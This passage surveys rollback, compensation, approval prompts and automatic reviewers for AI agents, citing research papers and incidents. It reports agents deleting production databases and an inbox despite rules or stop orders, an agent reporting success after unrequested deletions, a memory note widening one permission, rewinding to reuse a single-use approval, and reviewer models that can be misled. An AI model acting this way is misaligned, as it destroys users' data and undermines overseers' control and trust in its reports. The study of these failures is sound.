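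miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, proposes putting a program between the agent and every service it uses. Reads go straight through. The program turns emails into drafts, meeting invitations into tentative events and Slack messages into entries in a queue, and a person later approves or rejects the batch. Purchases, permission changes and permanent deletions each wait for explicit approval. In the post's example, a recruiting agent leaves 17 actions in the queue after a work session, and miclchen guesses that a person could skim them in three to five minutes.

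*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) delays an agent's outside effects for a whole task at a time and keeps its local changes reversible. As the agent works, the harness records which result led to which action, then checks the whole chain before it releases any outside effects. This could catch combinations of calls that look harmless individually, such as reading a salary file and then emailing a summary to a supplier.

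Delays can mislead the agent about what has happened. If it thinks a queued email has been sent, it may write a follow-up to a message the recipient never received. The harness can report the email as pending, which gives the agent more to keep track of. If the harness reports it as sent instead, a later rejection undermines any work the agent has since done on that assumption. Delays are also unsuitable for urgent repairs and for steps that need a real reply from the step before, such as a booking number.

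### An undo for system operators

Restoring a snapshot returns everything to an earlier state, including the parts that were fine. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes how to restore an earlier state without losing the work done since. The method was meant for people who run servers, whose mistakes caused roughly 20% to 50% of outages in the studies the paper cites.

One undo system built for an email server has three stages: rewind, repair and replay. Rewind restores the server's whole disk, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake. Next, the administrator fixes the cause in any way they like. The system then replays what users and outside senders did after the snapshot on the repaired server. If a badly configured spam filter had thrown away good mail for a day, replay would deliver that day's mail again through the corrected filter.

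Rewind and replay need different kinds of record. Rewind restores the whole disk without relying on a record of what changed, because after an unknown fault nobody can be sure which parts are wrong. Replay can't copy the old results forward, because that would bring the damage back. Instead, a proxy, a program between the users and the server, records what each person asked for, such as deleting a particular message, regardless of what the faulty server did in response.

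Replay may change things that users have already seen. To detect this, the system compares a fingerprint of what each user originally saw with what the repaired server produces. If a message has changed or disappeared, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox explaining why. If the user deleted a message after reading a version that has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again, because the original choice may no longer make sense.

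A bounce, the notice that tells a sender their mail was undeliverable, is harder to take back because the sender may already have reacted to it. Brown and Patterson delay the final bounce, typically by four hours, and meanwhile send a notice that delivery has failed but the server will try again. An administrator who fixes the fault within those hours can still deliver the mail. The design combines snapshots with delayed effects and compensation.

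With 10,000 simulated users, the undo system added from 62 milliseconds for an empty mail-sending session to 484 milliseconds for a typical mail-reading session. A single 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of the log. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The storage device's own restore command took eight seconds, but it destroyed every later snapshot, so the rewind could not be reversed. Replay handled 8.8 requests a second, and new requests arrived at up to 6.7 a second, so replaying half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes.

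Brown and Patterson had not yet tested the tool with human administrators. Their approach also depends on a narrow set of requests, because someone must define how to record, replay and compare each kind. Thirteen kinds covered the common uses of email, but an agent with a terminal can take many more kinds of action.

### Recording how to reverse each change

An inverse log undoes one change at a time, so it can leave unrelated later work alone. In *CoAgent*, every tool has three parts. The first runs just before the change and saves whatever an undo would need, which for DROP DATABASE is a full export of the database. The second makes the change, and the third is a script that reverses it. The framework deletes the saved material once the agent's session commits, which makes the session's changes final. Exporting a whole database before deleting it can take a lot of time and resources, but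 it makes restoring the database possible.

Writing a reversing script for every tool is a lot of work. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a language model do part of it. They argue that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so an agent should be free to act first if its user can undo the result.

For requests to web services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and the calls that reverse them. If the table has no entry for an action, GoEX asks the model to write the reversing call, and after an undo it records whether the call worked. Patil and colleagues describe the principle as letting the model be wrong at most once. One failed undo may be acceptable for a chat message, but not for a deleted customer database. A developer who needs certainty can fill in the table by hand and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

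GoEX lets users choose between two ways to undo a database change. With reversal, the change takes effect and the model writes a command to undo it. Other people can keep working, but the undo may be wrong. With versioning, GoEX makes the change in a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all, and holds it open until the user accepts the change. This makes the undo certain, but other users may have to wait.

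GoEX tests the model's commands by running the action and its undo on a copy in an isolated container. Copying a large database would be impractical, so the model also writes a small stand-in database for the test. This should catch undo commands that are plainly wrong, but the stand-in contains only what the model put in it. If deleting a customer also deletes their invoices and the stand-in has no invoices, an undo that restores only the customer will pass. Patil and colleagues do not measure how often the generated undo commands work on real systems.

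### Sagas

Some actions have no inverse. Keeping a database transaction open through a long job also blocks everybody else, so *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) splits the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T1, T2, ..., Tn. Each takes effect on its own, and other transactions can run in between. Each step Ti has a compensating transaction Ci that makes up for it.

If every step succeeds, the saga runs T1, T2, ..., Tn. If step Tj fails, the database cancels whatever Tj had begun and then compensates for the completed steps by running Cj−1, ..., C2, C1. It works in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. But other people can see and act on half-finished work. For example, a customer who pays in step 2 and gets a refund after step 3 fails is without the money in the meantime.

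Suppose an agent moves a customer to a larger database server in four steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Create the new server and copy the data to it | C1: delete the new server |
| T2 | Charge the upgrade fee | C2: refund the fee |
| T3 | Switch the customer's application to the new server | C3: switch back, and copy back any data written in the meantime |
| T4 | Email the customer's staff that the upgrade is complete | None |

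If T3 fails, the agent refunds the fee and deletes the new server. The customer is back on the old server, and nobody has received a false message. If the agent had sent the email right after creating the server and the charge or the switch had then failed, it could still have compensated for the other steps, but the staff would have read about an upgrade that didn't happen.

Sending the email last avoids this because no later step can fail. If a saga has n steps that each fail independently with probability p, and only step k has no compensation, the chance that the saga completes step k and then fails is (1 − p)^k × (1 − (1 − p)^(n − k)). With four steps and a 5% chance of failure at each, that is 13.5% if the email goes first, 8.8% if it goes second, 4.3% if it goes third and zero if it goes last.

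If the email definitely fails, the agent can try again or run C3, C2 and C1. A lost reply is harder, because the agent can't tell whether the email went out. Sometimes the irreversible step can't go last, because a later step depends on it. Every step after it should then be safe to repeat until it succeeds, because the agent can no longer go back. A saga with two irreversible steps has the same problem, because only one of them can go last.

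*CoAgent* applies this ordering across several agents. It marks tools as unrecoverable if they send outside mail or make payments, and blocks calls to them until every agent earlier in an agreed order has committed its work.

### Sagas for agents

Sagas normally rely on a programmer who knows the steps in advance. An agent chooses many of its steps as it goes, so the harness needs another way to find the compensations.

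In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model plans the whole job first and pairs each step with a compensation. The system keeps three kinds of record outside the model's context: the data the task works on, a log of operations with the reasoning behind them, and a graph of which operations depend on which. When something goes wrong, the system follows the graph to find the affected steps and the order in which to compensate for them. In an example about travel to a wedding, a traffic alert affects one guest's drive, and the system uses the graph to find the gift shop and tailor visits that depend on it. Separate agents with short contexts check the work, because models are unreliable judges of their own output.

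Chang and Geng report that standalone models often lost track of a plan's overall constraints, particularly after unexpected changes, and that SagaLLM did better. Their scenarios, which include the wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner, are planning problems, so the results give little evidence of how well the system would undo changes to a live service.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM depends on a language model to write the workflow, choose the compensations and work out their inputs. A mistake in any of these can leave a side effect behind. RAC instead writes each tool call to a permanent log before running it and updates the entry with the result. The agent can choose its steps freely, because the log shows what it actually did. When a call fails, RAC goes through these steps:

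1. If the error looks temporary, RAC repeats the call, pausing between attempts.
2. If that doesn't work, it asks a model to find another tool for the same job.
3. If that fails too, it uses the log to compensate for the completed steps, starting with the latest. It takes the inputs from the logged calls, such as the confirmation number needed to cancel a flight.
4. It adds a report of what it undid to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

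RAC first looks for a tool's compensation in its MCP description, then in definitions from the developer, and asks a model only if neither has one.

Perera and colleagues tested RAC on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and on REALM-Bench, a set of planning and scheduling tasks with disruptions. An agent can finish every original REALM-Bench task by retrying, so they added some that it cannot finish and must therefore undo. On complex problems, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by a language model, or more, in both time taken and tokens used. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes and that its provider charges for.)

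Those figures cover speed and cost, but RAC also has two safety weaknesses. First, if it finds no compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unrecognized call as irreversible. Second, if a compensation fails, RAC's published algorithm stops and reports the error without undoing the remaining steps.

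Kang and colleagues also object that SagaLLM and STRATUS, an undo system for agents that repair cloud services, let people audit the rollback only after the action has run.

### Discarding only the work that depends on a mistake

Running every compensation back to the start can undo good work. If an agent has completed ten tasks and the third was wrong, only the third and the tasks that relied on it need to be undone. Identifying those tasks requires a record of what each task read as well as what it wrote.

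Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, call this record a task's footprint. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes. To undo a task, a harness would use footprints to find every later task that read something the task wrote, then every later task that read something those tasks wrote, and so on until it found no more. It would discard these later tasks and could keep the others.

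Mraz and colleagues mainly use footprints to order the work of agents that run in parallel. They suggest that footprints could also save the sound parts of a failed plan, but haven't tested this. Their main example is a change to Django, a web framework. One agent removes an outdated option from a core component, and three others then update the code that uses it. Two of the three edit the same test file, and one of those two also relies on a stored value that the first agent has deleted. Every agent completes its own task, but the combined code fails its tests.

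Mraz and colleagues compared ways of scheduling this job, averaging over five runs. Running the agents in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time than running them one by one, but caused errors. They then gave the failed plan back to the planning model so that it could add the missing dependencies. The corrected plan succeeded, was still 1.23 times as fast as running the agents one by one, and used a similar number of tokens.

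It is hard to tell what an agent has read. Mraz and colleagues propose counting everything it received as input or saw through its tools. This is safe but can be too broad. An agent that searched an entire codebase before changing one line would appear to depend on every earlier edit, so undoing any of them would discard its work too.

### When the agent goes back but the world does not

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so an agent can return to an earlier point after a crash. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 major frameworks and found that none ensured a tool call takes effect exactly once. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. Bob controls the service that confirms receipts, and he makes it return a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from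 before the transfer, and the agent pays again.

The bank would reject a second request with the same reference number. An ordinary program could save the number and send it again, but the restored agent writes a new request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. Bob receives $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate on its own. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make its output repeatable, doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

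Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. The test is small, but a stronger model would probably fail in the same way, because a correctly generated random reference number is new every time.

Rewinding an agent can also make a used permission look unused. An employee might get a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, let the agent use it, and then rewind the agent to just after the approval. The agent's context then shows the approval as unused, and the employee can tell the agent to delete another customer's data. Both attempts at this succeeded against a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine, but a server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt.

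Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence, which they had not yet built. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the call had the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old reply without running it again. If the purpose had changed, it would block the call until someone started a new branch of the task. It would also warn the agent about used credentials. The comparison could go wrong too. If a user really wanted to send Bob another $500 after a restore, the request would look exactly like a repeat.

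Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address the opposite problem. Restoring both the agent and its surroundings can remove everything the agent learned from its failure, so it may fail the same way again. A reviewing model checks the agent's progress when the agent asks for help and at intervals that shorten when progress looks poor. If the reviewer decides to roll back, another step narrows down where the trouble began and picks the latest checkpoint without the obstacle. A memory outside the checkpoints keeps the goal, facts about the environment, the routes already tried and an analysis of the last failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation because the rollback changes it.

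The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks of long tasks. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible version of it does at least as well as methods with a more limited choice of checkpoints, because it has more options. The proof doesn't guarantee that the reviewing model will choose well.

After a rollback, an agent should delete its notes about changes that were undone and keep its notes about changes that weren't. If a simulated environment is fully rolled back, a note that the agent has picked up a key becomes false and should be deleted. A note that the agent has paid Bob by bank transfer must stay, because the rollback doesn't reverse the payment. An agent on a live system will usually need to delete some notes and keep others.

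### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Some agents change their own prompts, tools and settings while they work, and a bad change can persist long after the task that led to it. *EvoUndo* requires two extra programs for every such change. One runs before the change and saves what an undo will need, and the other performs the undo. If the agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the first program must save the 30 and record that the setting existed. If the setting didn't exist before the change, the undo has to delete it.

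An undo that works in one state of the harness can therefore fail in another. *EvoUndo* tests each undo on 20 hidden variations that resemble the familiar states and 20 that differ more sharply. It accepts the change only if the undo works on at least 19 in each group.

The model gpt-oss-120b made one attempt at each of 600 tasks. It produced 281 acceptable changes and 122 that didn't improve the harness enough. The other 197 were improvements that failed the undo test. Telling the model what kind of error it had made and letting it try again repaired none of them.

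Most of the 197 cases failed because the set of undo commands was too limited. The original commands could restore settings and prompts but could not, for example, put a component back in its old place in a chain of programs. A solver with full access to the harness's state could repair only 48 cases with the original commands, compared with 191 after the researchers added more. With the larger set, the model repaired 142 of the 143 cases that needed it. For the 48 cases repairable with the original commands, more precise feedback about which parts of the state were still wrong raised the number of repairs from zero to 38. Adding that feedback to the larger command set reduced repairs from 142 to 133, but a second model did not show this drop.

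### Whether better models will make undo unnecessary

In 2024, Patil and colleagues doubted that better training could replace outside safeguards, partly because the real effects of an action are hard to predict. Models have improved a lot since then, and a good enough agent might rarely make mistakes and might clean up after itself when it did, so their doubt needs checking against newer evidence.

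Better models help avoid and resolve conflicts. In the coding tests by Mraz and colleagues, plans from Claude Opus 4.8 caused fewer conflicts than plans from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly because Opus divided the work into fewer parts. A capable agent can also read two conflicting edits and write a version that keeps both, which can't be done with a log of inverse operations.

Other failures have little to do with the model's ability. In the Django example, each agent did its own job correctly, and Mraz and colleagues argue that a better model would not have prevented the clash. A better model can't reconstruct a deleted database that nobody backed up, and after a restore it can't account for a payment that is no longer in its context. In the *EvoUndo* experiment, the same model repaired far more cases once it had better commands.

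*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery directly. Agents ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the service carried out a request but its reply was lost. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could do normally, they succeeded with the fault only 46.7% of the time. The main models were small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the gap also appeared with the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The 3-billion-parameter model recovered slightly more often than the 8-billion-parameter one, though the difference could be due to chance.

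The service's capabilities made a clearer difference. On the three tasks where the service could recognize a repeated request, every agent that attached a suitable label to its requests recovered. On five other tasks, where it could not, repeating the request duplicated the effect every time. A reduced version of *EvoUndo* did only slightly better than simple retrying, because its log was on the agent's side and could not record whether the remote service had acted.

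This evidence applies less to the strongest current models than it seems to, because the test harness was set to repeat failed calls. A careful agent might first check whether the payment had gone through, but only if the service provided a way to do so.

Better models will probably need undo less often and could write much of the code for it. But companies are likely to give them larger jobs and wider permissions, so each mistake could do more damage. Few researchers have built rollback into their agents so far. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

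## When an agent should ask before acting

If an action can't be undone, any harm has to be prevented before the agent acts. Most designs therefore let an agent take reversible actions alone but require it to ask a person before taking irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi's five classes refine this rule. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies it to security teams that respond to break-ins on company networks. The system gathers information freely. It takes reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, once a second model has checked its reasoning, but it can't disconnect a machine until a person clicks a button to approve it. The system must also write a rollback script for every action it proposes, but the experiments measure how well and how quickly it detects intruders, not whether the scripts work.

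Disconnecting a machine is easy to reverse, but it needs approval because of the disruption until the machine is reconnected. Other versions of the rule also mix reversibility with severity. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk everyday actions by its coding agent, Codex, should go through without friction, and higher-risk ones should be stopped for review.

A simple calculation supports the rule and shows what it leaves out. Suppose an action has probability p of being a mistake, the mistake would do harm L, and a person asked to approve it would notice the mistake with probability c. Asking prevents p × c × L of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when that exceeds the burden of the interruption. A working undo reduces L to the effort of running the undo, so asking is rarely worthwhile. Without one, L stays large. The rule depends only on L, but even when L is large, asking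 is of little use if c is close to zero.

### How often agents do things they can't undo

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from its public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

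That 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. At the same rate, a company's agents making 100,000 calls a day would take 800 irreversible actions, or one every 36 seconds of an eight-hour day. An agent making 100 calls per task would take at least one irreversible action in 55% of its tasks if such calls were spread evenly, but they probably aren't. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where version histories make many changes easy to reverse. In replayed customer-service runs, by contrast, nearly every change produced an approval request.

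Waghmare and Sufi classify 115 of 536 tools (about 21%) as irreversible, far more than 0.8%. The definitions differ, and agents also call harmless tools much more often than dangerous ones.

Claude had to guess whether a call in the study could be undone, because that depends on backups and permissions that often aren't described in the text of the call. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the data by hand. They could not tell real actions from simulated ones, or see how separate calls combined into a longer task. In their validation, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The data covers one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026.

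### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for people with about ten sessions to around 9% for experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

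Anthropic's researchers think that as users gain experience, they move from checking every step to watching and stepping in. The data is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

Watching an agent and interrupting it also works only for mistakes that happen slowly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, by Crane's account, and nobody could have interrupted it in time. Supervising this way carries little risk when the work is reversible, because the person can repair mistakes they fail to stop.

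Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Of its stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. An agent that asks many questions may therefore not be asking about the dangerous steps.

### What people notice when an agent asks

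Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are for routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

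Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each call before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The human testers caught only six that the reviewer missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making the reviewer the default. The testers were not working on code they cared about, so real developers might do better on their own systems.

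Other research suggests that developers don't always look closely at the actions they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents did this more often than those who didn't, though heavier users may have heard of more incidents. Yet 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical or production code.

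*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

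The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Yan's figures imply that they stopped about 40% of it, compared with about 54% for the model and about 60% for the people asked to approve every action. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, a person had approved 133.

The prompts probably explain much of the gap between 60% and 13.6%. Yan's participants saw a few everyday actions, while Anthropic's testers saw long runs of commands. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. That study linked 105 of its 290 reports of damaged files to problems with user review. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts;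 some involved both.

Fewer prompts alone won't solve this. Yan's rule writers saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything, and still blocked less. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed, and that tools not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may only be approving out of fatigue.

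### Having a second model decide

Several coding tools now send most of these decisions to a model. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and needs permission to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to a reviewing model, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way forward four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

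Cursor, the editor PocketOS used, has a similar reviewer. It blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

With so few questions, a person has time to read each one, but the protection now depends on which actions the reviewer recognizes as risky. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, a category that includes irreversible operations, so about one in ten would have passed. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox, so changes to a live database that the agent can reach from there would get no review.

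Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible if the review is a separate, deliberate step. The 13.6% result gives little reason to expect one more prompt in a long session to help much. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans differently from individual requests.

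### Working out the way back before approval

POLAR, the guard by Kang and colleagues, produces a list of steps for undoing the proposed calls that a reviewer could check. A domain expert first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. At every turn, POLAR rebuilds a picture of the current data from the database and the calls that have actually run. It then goes through the proposed calls from newest to oldest, looks up a reversing step for each, and gives that step a score φ.

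| Way back | Score φ of the step |
|---|---|
| Exact inverse | w, the list author's confidence, up to 1 |
| Inverse that works under a condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee |
| None, or an effect on outsiders | 0 |

A sequence π gets the score of its weakest step, φ(π) = min φ(u) over the steps u in π. If an agent rebooks a flight, the compensation might have w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, which gives a score of 0.855 and passes the threshold of 0.8. If the same request also requires the agent to hand a parcel to a courier, the sequence's score drops to zero and POLAR reports the handoff as the reason.

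POLAR scores a recovery by its weakest step, so ten steps at 0.855 score the same as one. The scores aren't probabilities, but if they were independent chances of success, all ten steps would work only 21% of the time. POLAR also doesn't try out the steps, so Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery would succeed.

A POLAR score can lead to a refusal, a question to the user or just a log entry. Only refusal has verified results. Refusal helped four weaker models on airline tasks but often hurt on shop tasks. The two strongest models did worse even on airline tasks, by 0.07 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusing may do more harm when an agent's proposed changes are usually right.

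The version that asks before acting is the most relevant here, but it has no usable results because the archived scores conflict with the table Kang and colleagues first submitted. It also asks only for a yes or no, apparently without showing the recovery steps. This work does not test whether people make better decisions when they can see those steps.

### Penalties for side effects, 2017 to 2019

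Some earlier research tried to build caution into the agent itself. Agents then were usually programs that used reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine trained agents both to do a task and to return to the starting position. The agent continually estimates how well a return would go from any situation. If the estimate for its next move falls below a threshold, the agent drops the move and returns to the start. The aim was to spare people from resetting a robot by hand after each failed attempt.

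Krakovna, Orseau, Kumar, Martic and Legg took a different approach in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018, revised 2019). They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, β × d, where β sets how much side effects matter and d measures how many options the last action closed off:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S

Here s is the state after the action, and b is the baseline state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. R(y; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state y to state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if x can be reached from y and 0 if not. A refined version lowers the value when reaching x takes longer, so an undo that takes many steps is penalized more than a quick one.

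A server with a database that either exists or doesn't, and a service that is either running or stopped, has four possible states. If the agent stops the service, it can restart it and still reach all four, so d = 0. If it deletes a database that has no backup, it can no longer reach the two states in which the database exists, so d = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the agent can restore the database from a backup, deleting it has d = 0.

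If d compared the present with the start of the task, a colleague's later edit to a shared file would count as a side effect, and the agent could earn reward by reversing it. The baseline removes that incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

The method is hard to apply to live systems because nobody can list every state of a company's cloud account or say which states can be reached from which. The basic formula also weights every state equally, so losing customer records counts no more than losing a temporary file if each makes the same number of states unreachable.

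### Written rules and tests of them

Developers of current models mostly describe in words how cautious the models should be and train them to behave that way. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them to reason about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

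According to its *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic intends the model to have, likewise favours raising concerns or declining to proceed over acting on assumptions. Anthropic warns on the constitution's web page that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

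*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) discusses experiments on destructive actions from the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers strengthened patterns inside the model that they associate with emotions or personality traits, then looked at how much it deliberated and how often it took the destructive action. Strengthening patterns for negative emotions or for traits such as perfectionism made it more likely to stop and think. This suggests that a model's caution can change with its internal state even when its written rules stay the same.

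In outside tests, agents follow the rule unevenly. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a case in which a request escalates from archiving some items to deleting many. The agent deleted them without asking and reported success. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents acted on requests that could fit more than one record. In one setup, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action could be undone than when it could not, as the rule recommends. But in another setup, when Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned the other matching record only afterwards in 63% of runs.

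The known deletions are the strongest evidence against relying on written rules. The PocketOS agent deleted data even though its input included rules against destructive commands. Yan describes an agent that was told to "confirm before acting" but began deleting a safety researcher's inbox and did not stop when told to.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested such failures by rebuilding 96 reported incidents offline. Each rebuild has a control version that lacks only the suspected cause. One is based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a production database although its user had forbidden changes. In the rebuild, running the project's tests wipes the live data, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the rebuild and in none of the 15 control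 sessions. Across all the rebuilds, the five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs.

An agent trying to follow a rule to ask before destructive actions can still destroy data, because running tests looks harmless. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that repeating the rule left most of the harm in place. Warning the agent of the specific hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests drop the production database, reduced the harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Requiring the user's confirmation eliminated it. This is good evidence for asking, but the tests were automated and did not include a developer tired from answering dozens of prompts.

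An agent's own notes can also lead it to ask less often. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before deleting one file from a developer's machine, and the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that this user wants no approval requests, "even for irreversible actions", which turns permission for one deletion into a standing policy.

A well-written rule can still be effective. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after a user wrongly accuses them of a mistake. The over-correction score fell from 41.9 to 13.2 with a written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any rollback or deletion. It fell to 11.9 with a gate in the harness that blocked destructive calls until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The rule was better at keeping agents from accepting the false accusation,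 while the gate could stop the damage after an agent had accepted it.

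## Whether to retry when the outcome is unknown

Even when an agent has approval to act, it may not know afterwards whether the action happened. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer $40 and gets no reply before its time limit runs out. The request may have failed on the way, it may still be running, or the charge may have gone through and only the reply got lost. The agent sees the same timeout in every case. If it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may never pay.

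Looking up the customer's charges may not show whether the earlier charge went through, because a charge still in progress won't be on the list yet, and some services take seconds or minutes to show new records.

### What each choice leads to

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this decision with four simulated software tasks: starting an automated workflow, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a comment on a code change. In every task the call has timed out and a lookup has found nothing. The model makes one choice, and the test program works out the result in each of the three situations that fit what the model has seen. The "original key" in the table is a label the agent sent with its first request so the service can recognize a repeat.

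| Choice | The request failed for good | The request is still running | The request succeeded, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Done once | Done once | Done once |
| Retry without a key, or with a different one | Done once | Done twice | Done twice |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | Not done | Done once, but the agent doesn't know | Done once, but the agent doesn't know |
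| Stop and report success | Not done | Done once | Done once |

A retry without the original key duplicates the effect in two of the three situations. Waiting never duplicates the effect, but it leaves the work undone if the request failed. Stopping and reporting success leaves the right result in two situations, although the agent has no evidence for its report. A test that checked only the final state would therefore rank reporting success without evidence above retrying without the key. Liu and colleagues avoid this by scoring three things separately: whether the evidence justified a retry, how many times the effect occurred, and whether the agent completed the recovery.

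The test gives the three situations equal weight, but real timeouts won't be evenly split among them, and duplicates and omissions rarely do equal harm. If p is the chance that the request failed for good, D the harm of a duplicate and M the harm of leaving the work undone, an unprotected retry does less harm on average when p × M > (1 − p) × D. If p = 1/3, M must be more than twice D. The agent should resend an alert about a failing server, because paging an engineer twice is much better than not paging them, but sending a supplier $50,000 twice is usually worse than paying a day late.

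### When a retry is justified

Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule, which ignores costs and probabilities:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

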